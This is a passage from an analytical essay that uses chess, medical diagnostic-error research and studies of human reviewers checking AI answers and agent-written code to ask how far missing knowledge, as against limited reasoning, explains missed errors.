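Chabris and Hearst thought both recognition and analysis were important, and that the dispute over which dominates "appears currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless". Gobet agreed that players need both, and he and Simon had already made that argument against Holding. But he thought researchers could still measure how much each contributes, and he had a stake in the answer because he had developed the SEARCH model.

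One of his reasons was that strong players can sometimes find the best move in less than ten seconds, with very little search. Another was that theories make different predictions about how the number of moves a player examines changes with skill, and researchers can check these by asking players to think aloud. SEARCH also makes numerical predictions. With 150,000 chunks, about grandmaster level in the model, it generates 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These percentages describe where candidate moves come from but don't predict how many more blunders a player should make with a sixth of the time, the number missing from the argument about Monaco.

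His first reason was that computer scientists can vary knowledge and search independently. He cited a 1981 report by Hans Berliner, which estimated how much search different kinds of chess knowledge could replace. A chess program judges positions with rules or a trained network and looks ahead with a separate procedure, so a programmer can improve either one without changing the other. Kuperwajs and colleagues varied only the search depth when they compared Stockfish's choices at depths 1 and 15.

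This is good evidence that knowledge and search are different things, since a program can have more of one without more of the other. But the two may interact, in which case neither contributes a fixed share of the program's strength. The separation also depends on what the programmer holds constant. If better judgement takes longer to compute, a program with a fixed time per move will search less deeply as its knowledge improves.

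Berliner's estimates are much less informative about people. Gobet noted that computers can make up for missing knowledge with an enormous search, while people cannot, because they process information too slowly and there are too many possible positions. A trade-off between knowledge and search in a program therefore needn't hold for a person. He suggested using Berliner's results to design experiments that give human players additional knowledge and measure the effects. Such experiments could show how much the knowledge improves their moves. But the specialists in the 2009 study searched differently in familiar kinds of positions, and an experimenter cannot hold a person's search constant while she learns.

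## The dispute over the causes of diagnostic error in medicine

Medical researchers have long argued over whether doctors miss diagnoses mainly because of faulty reasoning or mainly because of missing knowledge. As part of that dispute, they have run the kind of experiment that Gobet suggested for chess.

Scott (2009), in *Errors in clinical reasoning*, argues that diagnostic errors come mainly from faulty reasoning. Doctors miss or delay the correct diagnosis in 5% to 14% of acute hospital admissions. Scott attributes most errors in clinical reasoning to "frailty of human thinking" under complexity, uncertainty and time pressure. Experienced doctors recognise familiar patterns and use mental shortcuts, which usually work. Psychologists call the result a cognitive bias when a shortcut fails. In availability bias, a doctor favours the diagnosis that comes to mind most easily, perhaps because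 she saw a case of it yesterday. In premature closure, she accepts her favoured diagnosis before checking it properly. Scott reports that premature closure is very common at every level of expertise, while deficient medical knowledge is rarely responsible for diagnostic errors.

Premature closure counts as a reasoning limit, as it did for the chess candidate masters who stopped looking for a shorter checkmate. Scott proposed teaching doctors about biases and how to monitor their own thinking, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether this prevents errors.

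Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University in Canada, has opposed this view in papers with various co-authors. Both sides distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning* (2010) found very little evidence that System 1 is to blame for diagnostic errors, and reported that experts are just as likely to err when they try to be systematic. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors occur in both systems and come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge, not from errors of processing".

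The two sides are partly using different words for the same failure to "access" knowledge. For example, a doctor may have read about a disease but not think of it at the bedside. Norman and colleagues can count this as a knowledge problem, while Scott can count it as a reasoning problem. "It never crossed my mind" comes first in Scott's list of explanations that doctors commonly give for wrong diagnoses.

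The two sides disagree about what would reduce errors. If biased, hasty thinking causes most of them, doctors should improve when they slow down or learn to recognise biases. If missing knowledge causes most of them, slowing down should make little difference, and doctors should improve when they learn more about particular diseases.

### Assigning causes from patients' records

Much of the support for the reasoning view comes from retrospective reviews, in which experts study past cases and decide what went wrong. In a 2005 review of 100 diagnostic errors, Mark Graber and two colleagues attributed only about 3% of the errors to knowledge deficits and the vast majority to flawed reasoning, according to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020).

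One of these errors could easily have been classified as a lack of knowledge instead. A patient with a bone marrow disease called myelodysplastic syndrome had a persistently high white blood cell count, and the doctor wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The review classified the error as overestimating the usefulness of a clinical finding. But Mamede and colleagues point out that a doctor may know about the syndrome without knowing one of the ways it can appear. In that case, nothing would have prompted her to doubt the sepsis diagnosis, and the same record would be evidence of missing knowledge.

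Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, examined correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Seven recently retired specialists in internal medicine agreed on the steps a doctor should consider when a patient is short of breath. Four of them then reviewed the records of 247 such patients in five Dutch hospitals and noted every "suboptimal cognitive act", meaning a fault in diagnostic reasoning that contributed, or could have contributed, to a diagnostic error. They found 565 of these faults in 163 records, but only 34 patients had a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. The records of those 34 patients averaged 4.7 faults, compared with 1.9 in the other 213.

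The reviewers could see what a doctor had failed to do but not why, so the researchers also interviewed 48 of the 58 residents (doctors in specialist training) who had made the faults. Of the 476 faults they classified by cause, 26% were slips or lapses, such as forgetting to order a test, and 58% were "mistakes", in which the doctor acted as intended without knowing that the action was wrong.

This large category includes both ignorance and faulty reasoning. One resident relied on a sputum test even though the patient had already received antibiotics, which made the result inconclusive. The resident had just started working as a physician and "did not know that yet". Another resident skipped a blood test for clots because a different diagnosis already seemed most likely. The first lacked a fact, and the second seems to have stopped considering alternatives too early, but the study classifies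 both as mistakes.

The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on whether there was a fault at all. When two of them independently read the same 25 records, they agreed on this in 76% of cases. The study gives a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.28, which implies that they would have agreed in about 67% of cases by chance.

Another difficulty is that reviewers often know how a case ended. Zwaan and colleagues thought this had little effect on their results, since most of the records with faults involved neither a diagnostic error nor harm to the patient. Zwaan, Monteiro and others later tested the effect by giving experts on diagnostic error descriptions of cases in which two diagnoses were equally likely, and asking which biases the doctor had shown. The experts found twice as many biases when a final test implied that the doctor had chosen wrongly, although the doctor's reasoning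 was the same. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present.

Interviewing the doctor doesn't solve this problem, because she knows the outcome too and may want to justify herself. Graber's figure of 3% could still be roughly right, but reviews of this kind can't establish it.

### Slowing doctors down

Experiments avoid hindsight because the researchers decide in advance what to change. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group averaged 69 seconds per case and scored 44.5%, while the careful group averaged 89 seconds and scored 45.0%.

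This is evidence against the idea that a simple instruction to slow down prevents many errors. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the careful residents spent only 20 seconds more on each case. The researchers also did not assign residents to groups at random, since they tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011. In both groups, residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong, but people generally spend longer on harder cases, so this doesn't mean that the extra thought misled them.

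In a later experiment, researchers randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to instructions to work quickly or slowly. They also interrupted some of the cases, which should hinder System 2 (slow, deliberate reasoning) by filling working memory. *Diagnostic Reasoning*, a summary on the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's ICE Blog, reports that neither instructions to go slowly nor interruptions changed accuracy in this line of research. It also reports that experienced doctors were more accurate than junior ones. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions* (2022) describes three more experiments on whether interruptions harm diagnosis. In one, 42 residents had to break off halfway through a case to solve word puzzles.

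ALQahtani and colleagues found in 2016 that severe time pressure increased novices' diagnostic errors. But the researchers repeatedly told participants that they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious as well as hurried.

The best evidence for the reasoning view comes from experiments in which researchers tell doctors how to use their time. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), researchers showed residents a series of cases with diagnoses, then asked them to diagnose new cases with similar symptoms. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the earlier cases misled the residents, but asking them to reflect on their diagnoses reduced the effect. To reflect, a doctor returns to the case, lists the findings that support or contradict her first diagnosis, and does the same for the alternatives.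 Nobody teaches her anything about the diseases, so if she corrects her diagnosis, she must already have known enough to do so, and limited reasoning was a cause of her original error.

But reflection can help only if the doctor knows enough. In another experiment published in 2010, Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues found that careful analysis improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but not of simple ones. For medical students, the reverse was true. These results fit the claim that knowledge and reasoning interact, since residents could probably already solve the simple cases, while students probably lacked the knowledge to solve the complex ones however carefully they thought.

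### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowledge can prevent availability bias. Courses on biases had made doctors more aware of them but had mostly not improved their diagnoses, so the researchers instead taught 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals about diseases.

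The researchers randomly assigned residents to spend two hours studying either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. For each written case, the residents gave a diagnosis and then compared it with the alternatives in a table, listing the findings that supported each diagnosis, the findings that counted against it, and the expected findings that were absent. They then picked out the discriminating features (findings strongly associated with only one of the diseases) and checked their table against one that four experts had filled in.

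A week later, the residents took part in what they believed were two unrelated studies. In one, they read five cases with diagnoses attached and rated how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. Four cases served only to hide the study's purpose. The fifth was a case of inflammatory bowel disease for some residents and acute viral hepatitis for others, again assigned at random. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six patients had other conditions.

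A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one scored 0.5. Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases averaged 0.40 on the three cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, compared with 0.24 for residents who had studied the other group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.27). The residents with the relevant training also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often.

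Doctors who learned more about the diseases therefore made fewer errors that looked like biased reasoning, even though nobody had warned them about the bias or told them to think harder. A reviewer of the other residents' errors could reasonably have coded many of them as availability bias without seeing that a lesson a week earlier would have prevented some.

The results for the other three cases show more about how the two causes combine, but they need sorting. Mamede and colleagues call residents "immunised" if they had studied the group of diseases that included the misleading one. On the cases that resembled the other disease, these residents scored 0.36 and the "non-immunised" ones 0.41. But here it was the non-immunised residents who had studied the relevant diseases, since everyone had studied one group or the other. Sorted by whether the training covered the diseases in the test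 cases, the average scores are:

| | After a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Trained on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The misleading case cost residents 0.12 if they had not studied the relevant diseases, and only 0.01 if they had. We can treat these scores as detection rates and apply the earlier arithmetic for types of miss, with training as one fix and the absence of a misleading case as the other. If neither fix ever does harm, the share of diagnoses that either fix would have rescued exceeds the share that needed both by

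0.40 + 0.36 − 0.24 − 0.41 = 0.11.

So among residents without the relevant training, the misleading case led to about 12 errors in every 100 diagnoses, and the training would have prevented at least 11 of those 12. These errors happened both because a recent case had misled the doctor and because she did not know well enough how the diseases differ. Scott and Norman would each have identified a real cause.

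The estimate is rough because the trial gives good evidence that training helped after a misleading case, but much weaker evidence that it helped more than it did without one. The gap of 0.11 corresponds to the overall difference between the immunised and non-immunised groups, which had a p-value of 0.17. If training helped equally with and without a misleading case, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in six. Mamede and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = 0.02) between their group labels and the misleading case, but after the sorting, this interaction measures the average benefit of training.

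### Measuring knowledge instead of teaching it

In the other 2020 experiment, Mamede and colleagues tested whether doctors who already knew more would resist the bias better. They first showed 62 residents in Rotterdam some cases with diagnoses, as in the Brazilian trial. The residents then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen. Finally, they saw the name of a disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time, and had up to two seconds to decide whether each belonged to it. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by how accurately they had judged the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

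On the four vulnerable cases, the residents who knew less gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for those who knew more. On the other four cases, the groups made this kind of error about equally often, 0.61 and 0.52 times. The two groups had similar years of practice and reported similar experience with the diseases, so the test measured a difference between them that years of practice would not have shown.

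Both groups spent about 80 seconds on each vulnerable case. Mamede and colleagues infer that the groups differed in what they knew, not in how they reasoned. But the groups could have reasoned differently in the same amount of time, because a doctor who quickly recognises a discriminating feature might have time to test another diagnosis. The researchers also measured knowledge rather than assigning it. Residents who knew more may have been more able or more attentive in other ways, and a test with a two-second limit may partly reward quickness. The Brazilian trial is stronger on this point because it randomly assigned what participants studied.

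### What the training changed

The Brazilian residents lost 60% of the available points on the vulnerable cases even with the relevant training. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often doctors err in practice. The training removed only about a fifth of the points lost, 0.16 out of 0.76. Further knowledge might have prevented some of the remaining errors, and more careful reasoning others. The trial therefore doesn't support the broader claim that missing knowledge causes most diagnostic errors. The benefit of a lesson also doesn't show that the residents knew less than they should have.

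A more serious objection is that the training also gave residents practice in reasoning, since they spent two hours weighing diagnoses against each other rather than just reading a list of features. This objection holds only in part, because the residents who scored 0.24 had done the same exercise with other diseases, and a general habit of comparing diagnoses should have helped them just as much. The advantage must have come from something specific to the diseases studied.

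The training may have given residents more than knowledge. A resident who works through how coeliac disease differs from inflammatory bowel disease learns some facts, but she also practises the inference she will need in the test. The trial can't separate these two effects. Part of the benefit could also have come from availability, because the test used new cases of diseases that residents had studied a week earlier, which may have made the correct diagnoses easier to recall.

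The training was deliberately specific to certain diseases, and the trial did not show that it transfers to others. The trial also couldn't measure transfer between the two groups of diseases, because every resident received one kind of training or the other and there was no untrained group for comparison. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might not last beyond a week or extend to experienced doctors, other biases or real patients. In practice, doctors have to look for the relevant findings themselves, and a wrong first impression can stop them from looking.

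Researchers still have not settled the dispute. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that earlier studies implicate cognitive factors in most diagnostic errors, but that researchers have studied them mainly in experiments and simulations. *Clarifying the muddle* (2026) finds that many position papers and guidelines present biases as a primary cause of medical error. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (2026) lists both biases and insufficient knowledge among the factors that interact to produce reasoning errors.

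According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure "to a comparable degree". This can be true if it means that each is a cause of about as many errors as the other, but not if it means that half the errors are due to bias alone and half to missing knowledge alone. If the Brazilian figures are roughly right, nearly all the errors that availability bias caused among residents would also have missing knowledge as a cause.

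## What reference material and extra time change in an evaluator

The Brazilian training gave doctors both facts about diseases and practice in using them. Reference material and extra time, the help people usually propose for those who check AI work, also affect a reviewer in several ways each, though they look simpler. In an experiment like the invented one with detection rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.70, the experimenter treats the reference material as knowledge and the extra hour as reasoning, and some of their other effects would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

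### What a page of reference material does

Suppose the gift-card reviewer gets a page about race conditions. If she didn't know that requests can overlap, the page gives her knowledge.

A reference page can also show a reviewer where to look. Suppose she already knows thirty common faults, including race conditions, and needs two minutes to check a program for each. In ten minutes she can check for five. If the program has a race condition and that fault is twelfth on her list, she misses it. With a page on race conditions in front of her, she checks for one first and finds it. The experimenter then attributes the original miss to missing knowledge, although the page contained nothing new to her and she lacked only the time to work through her list.

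A page can also contain the inference that the reviewer is supposed to make. It might explain race conditions with an example in which two people withdraw money from one bank account at the same moment, and list the steps in the order that loses a withdrawal. A reviewer who knows that requests overlap, but loses track when she follows two at once, can now find the fault in the gift-card code by comparing it with the example line by line. She had missed the fault because she couldn't do the tracing, which the example now provides, but the experimenter concludes that she lacked knowledge.

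Reading also takes time, which matters if the experimenter counts it as part of the review. Suppose a reviewer needs 90 minutes to find the fault unaided, but only eight after a thorough lesson. She has ten minutes for the review, or 70 with an extra hour. If she had the lesson a week earlier, outside the review time, she catches the fault within the ten minutes. She would still miss it with the extra hour alone, so of the two changes, only the added knowledge fixes her miss.

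Suppose the same lesson is a text that takes six minutes to read during the review. If she has the text but only ten minutes in total, she has four minutes left for the code and misses the fault. If she has the extra hour but no text, she still misses it, because she has 70 minutes and needs 90 without the lesson. With both, she has 64 minutes for the code, far more than she needs, and finds the fault. She therefore seems to need both the lesson and the extra time. A group of such reviewers would show a strong interaction between knowledge and time, caused entirely by the time they spent reading.

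Finally, a text helps only readers who know enough to use it. Suppose the page recommends "a suitable isolation level", a database setting that controls how far simultaneous requests can affect each other. The advice is correct, but a reviewer who has never worked with databases won't understand it, so she misses the fault even with the page in front of her. An experimenter who assumes the page gave her the necessary knowledge will blame her reasoning, when she still lacked the background knowledge to understand the page.

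### What an extra hour does

The experimenter intends the extra hour for longer tracing, but the reviewer decides how to spend it. Each row of this table describes a different reviewer who misses the fault in ten minutes but catches it with an extra hour.

| What she does in the hour | What she had lacked |
|---|---|
| Follows two requests through the code step by step | Completed inferences |
| Remembers a similar bug from an old job | Access to a pattern she had stored |
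| Looks up how the database handles simultaneous reads | A fact |
| Sends two purchases at once to a test copy and checks the balance | A fact, which she learns by experiment |
| Reads the code again and sees a line she had skipped | Attention on the first reading |

In all five cases, the experimenter sees a reviewer catch the error when given the hour but no reference material, and would call them all reasoning limits. But the reviewer who looked up how the database behaves had a knowledge deficit, which she fixed herself. The one who remembered an old bug is hard to classify, just as Scott and Norman could disagree about a doctor who has read about a disease but doesn't think of it at the bedside. Even an experimenter who forbids lookups and test runs can't stop a reviewer from remembering.

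She may also not use the extra hour. If she is satisfied after eight minutes, she will approve the code whether she has two minutes left or 62. The experimenter then finds that extra time makes no difference and infers that she lacked knowledge, though she might have found the fault if she had kept looking. Similarly, the chess candidate masters stopped looking for a shorter mate after a few seconds, although nobody had limited their time.

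### Non-experts with the web and half an hour

GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, provides a well-known result about people with both reference material and extra time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors identified later.

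Blind guessing would score 25%. If each person either worked out an answer or guessed, the non-experts worked out a share *p* of the answers, where

*p* + (1 − *p*)/4 = 0.34,

so *p* = 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.53 for the experts.

Half an hour with web access clearly didn't make up for the non-experts' lack of training. But they all had both the time and the web, so we can't tell from their score how much either one helped, and people have interpreted it in opposite ways. *Sanity Checks* describes the hardest GPQA questions as "demanding deep, multi-step scientific reasoning". An opinion piece, From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, treats GPQA as a test of retrieving information.

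Either reading can explain the 34%. Perhaps the non-experts could find the facts but couldn't combine them, or perhaps they lacked the concepts needed to choose a search term and recognise the right page. If the chunking account is right, these may be two descriptions of one failure, because someone who hasn't learned a field's patterns has to hold too many separate facts in mind. Like the reviewer who couldn't use the advice about isolation levels, the non-experts had information they couldn't use, though they had far more of it.

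The choice of questions also affects the gap. The writers meant the questions to be "Google-proof", so the gap doesn't estimate how non-experts would do on ordinary questions. A large gap is inevitable on the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, because its 198 questions include only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) turned 191 of the Diamond questions into a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on oversight. Its creators asked experts to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert, so if non-experts miss them, that is partly by design.

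The people who attempted GPQA had to decide for themselves what to look up online. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether guidance on what to look up helps. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, for instance, the list included finding the exact meaning of two of the words.

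The list didn't help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 74% for those who didn't. In the first of two waves, it seems to have slightly lowered accuracy (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second there was no significant difference.

Recchia and colleagues suggest explanations much like the problems with the page on race conditions. Following the list may have used up attention that participants needed for their own ideas. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to guide a non-expert well. The subjects may also have needed background that nobody can pick up in 20 minutes. In the second wave, participants could take longer and earned $15 for each correct answer, but few took longer. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that neither guidance nor time helps people check such answers, without knowing that the guidance was weak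 and the extra time mostly unused.

### A chatbot for ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied help and time in the same experiment. Their 393 participants played city council members and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They worked from seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. An essay earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how far to trust them, and lost points for invented material, repetition and writing errors.

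Participants had either ten or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, for all of it, for the final third, or not at all. The average essay scores were:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
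| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

The interaction was strong (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001), so the differences in the last column vary more than chance would easily explain. Longer sessions helped people a great deal if they started on their own, and much less if they had the chatbot from the beginning. The averages also suggest that constant access to the chatbot helped people with little time and held back people with plenty, but this is less certain because constant access did not differ significantly from no access at either session length.

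The chatbot worked only from the seven documents, which every participant could also read, so it added no facts. This result therefore shouldn't be reported as an interaction between knowledge and time. The chatbot added summaries, a selection of what mattered, ready-made arguments and reassurance. Among people with ten minutes and early access, 36% said they used it to summarise the documents. Among those with 30 minutes and late access, 31% used it to confirm arguments they had already made.

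The chatbot may even have left people knowing less. After the task, the researchers asked participants to recall the main idea of each document. Among those given 30 minutes for the task, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of seven, while people who never had it scored 2.99. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that hadn't appeared in the chatbot's replies. People without the chatbot made about two more of these arguments when they had 30 minutes instead of ten, but people with constant access made only 0.07 more. The researchers suspect that early summaries made people stick to their first ideas.

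People given more time, however, also knew more. Among those without the chatbot, recall was 2.11 with ten minutes and 2.99 with 30, and scores on a test of facts from the documents were 50% and 58%. This supports only a modest version of the claim that an experimenter can't easily add time without adding knowledge, because the participants learned about the case in front of them. For the gift-card reviewer, that would be like remembering more of the program, rather than learning what a race condition is. Writing an essay is also a different task from finding an error, so the effects may differ in size in code review.

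### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Some reviewers use both kinds of help to confirm what they already believe. Participants in the experiment on research lists estimated each answer's chance of being correct before seeing GPT-4's choice, after seeing it, and after their research. Recchia and colleagues found that the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The second wave's bonus for correct answers didn't prevent this.

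Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements, and a participant who verifies several of them can become more confident in the conclusion without checking the false one.

A more charitable explanation is that the bias also came from a lack of knowledge, much as it did for the residents who fell for a misleading diagnosis because they hadn't studied the relevant diseases. A non-expert who can't tell which statement decides the question may have no better guide than how many of the statements turn out to be true. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was right most of the time. It was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answers would have scored slightly higher than the participants did. The participants'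 own research still had some value, since they moved less far towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

A reviewer of gift-card code who trusts the coding model might spend her extra hour confirming that the program finds the right card, checks the balance and subtracts the correct price. The program does all of this correctly for a single request, so she would become more confident and still miss the error. If a page on race conditions didn't shake her trust either, her miss would count as one that neither extra time nor reference material would fix, and her manager might think she wasn't capable of finding the error.

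Longer thought doesn't seem to reduce one-sidedness either. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. Among people who worked without the chatbot, this difference averaged 2.49 with ten minutes and 4.41 with 30. The number of arguments was higher by nearly the same proportion, 5.12 against 3.03, so the larger difference isn't strong evidence of greater bias. People who got the chatbot only for the last ten of their 30 minutes made about as many arguments and were less one-sided, at 3.42.

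Showing people both sides may help more. In another experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four questions after questioning an older chatbot, GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were right more often on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. This could be because reading both sides reduced their bias. But an argument for the right answer also contains facts and inferences that the reader may not have had, so the treatment, like the page on race conditions, doesn't isolate a single cause.

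### When the evaluator already knows the answer

An evaluator's own knowledge can make a method of checking look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. This was encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

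Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's when they didn't.

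A person using that strategy can beat the model without being able to judge its arguments. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20 of the 100, including 15 the model gets right and 5 it gets wrong. She answers those 20 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, of which 60 are right. Together they score 80. The extra five points come from things she knew and the model didn't, and they will disappear as models learn more.

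The message counts are indirect evidence for this strategy. People probably send more messages about hard questions whatever their strategy, just as the residents in Norman's experiment spent longer on the cases they got wrong. On a reading-comprehension test in the same study, the number of messages was unrelated to success. That fits the explanation, since few people could have known the answers in advance, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The reanalysis is still a good reason to test evaluators on questions whose answers they don't already know.

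### Checks that could not find the defect

In *Confirmation bias*, people had to judge subjects they knew little about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that were much easier to understand. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks provided. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and stop when they were satisfied.

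The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

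In 39 cases, the participant neither recognised nor repaired the defect. In 29 of them, the participant never tested any particular way the code might fail. Some asked the agent to check its own work without saying what it should look for.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Presumably everybody in the study knew that a refund reduces a bill, and inferring the correct balance from that takes one step, yet three of the 12 people who had this defect didn't fix it. In another task, the agent's code merged two classes if one began when the other ended, and only one person in 12 fixed it. The others probably understood that one class can follow another.

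The five cases of misread evidence are closer to a reasoning limit, because the participant had the crucial output on the screen but didn't draw the conclusion. Knowledge probably played a part too. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Time seems to have mattered even more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But they chose how long to spend, and anyone who found a defect needed more time to repair it and test the new version, so finding the defect must explain some of the extra five minutes. The figures don't show what would have happened if the researchers had made everyone spend 11 minutes on each task.

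After 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers who are this confident are unlikely to consult a manual or ask for more time.

A visible failure may make people check more carefully for a while. In two other tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. When a silent defect came directly after such a task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Participants learn little about a defect in one program from a visible failure in another, and they gain no extra time, so the most likely explanation is that the failure made them more suspicious. The evidence is weak because only six people had a task with correct code in between. Across all task orders, participants fixed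 silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%.

The participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks. The participants made additional checks equally often in both halves, but recognised more of the defects in the second. They may have become more suspicious, or they may have learned what kind of defect to expect, in which case the feedback also gave them knowledge.

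Besides giving an evaluator more to work with, reference material and extra time can change how she approaches the task. A manager who hands out a page on race conditions seems to doubt the code, and one who allows an extra hour seems to consider the decision important. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the programming tasks had felt low-stakes, so there had seemed little need for more effort. If a page makes a trusting reviewer suspicious, she may find the fault using knowledge she already had. The experimenter will then credit the facts on the page, unless reviewers who didn't get the page were made equally suspicious in some other way.

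## When a factorial experiment can isolate a cause

In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of two or more factors, such as reference material and extra time. The results show the average effect of each factor and how the factors interact, but not what caused any single miss. An average can also obscure large differences between groups. In the invented experiment described earlier, the reference material helped reviewers who had the extra hour far more than those who didn't.

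To attribute these effects to knowledge and reasoning, the experimenter has to show that the material changed only what reviewers knew and that the time changed only how far they reasoned.

Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to know whether an experiment has changed one mental process and left another alone, but they can directly observe only people's answers and how long they take to give them.

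### Changing one process and not the other

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a mental process as distinct if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter needs two selective manipulations, one that affects only the first part and one that affects only the second. A manipulation that affects both parts is confounded.

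One of his examples is an experiment that Seth Roberts published in 1981. Rats learned that after a light or sound came on, pressing a lever would bring food once a fixed time had passed. On some trials no food came, and the rats pressed faster until about the time when food was usually due, then slowed down. Roberts measured when the pressing peaked and how fast it was at the peak. When he changed the usual time of food from 20 seconds to 40, the peak came 20 seconds later, but the pressing rate at the peak hardly changed. When he raised the proportion of trials with food from 20% to 80%, the rats pressed 42 more times a minute at the peak, but the peak moved by only about one second. The rats therefore seem to have a clock that is separate from whatever controls how fast they press.

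Sternberg calls the time and height of the peak pure measures, because each reflects only one process. The argument needs both manipulations. If Roberts had changed only the time of food, the height might have stayed the same because nothing in the experiment could affect it. Changing the proportion of trials with food showed that the height could change without affecting the clock.

A reviewer's detection rate is a composite measure because it depends on both what she knows and how well she reasons. To learn about either from that rate, the experimenter also needs a combination rule, which states how knowledge and reasoning together produce it.

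Sternberg's best-known method, the additive-factor method of 1969, uses reaction time as the composite measure and addition as the rule. Suppose a task has two stages, and the second begins when the first ends. The total time is then

RT = *T*₁ + *T*₂.

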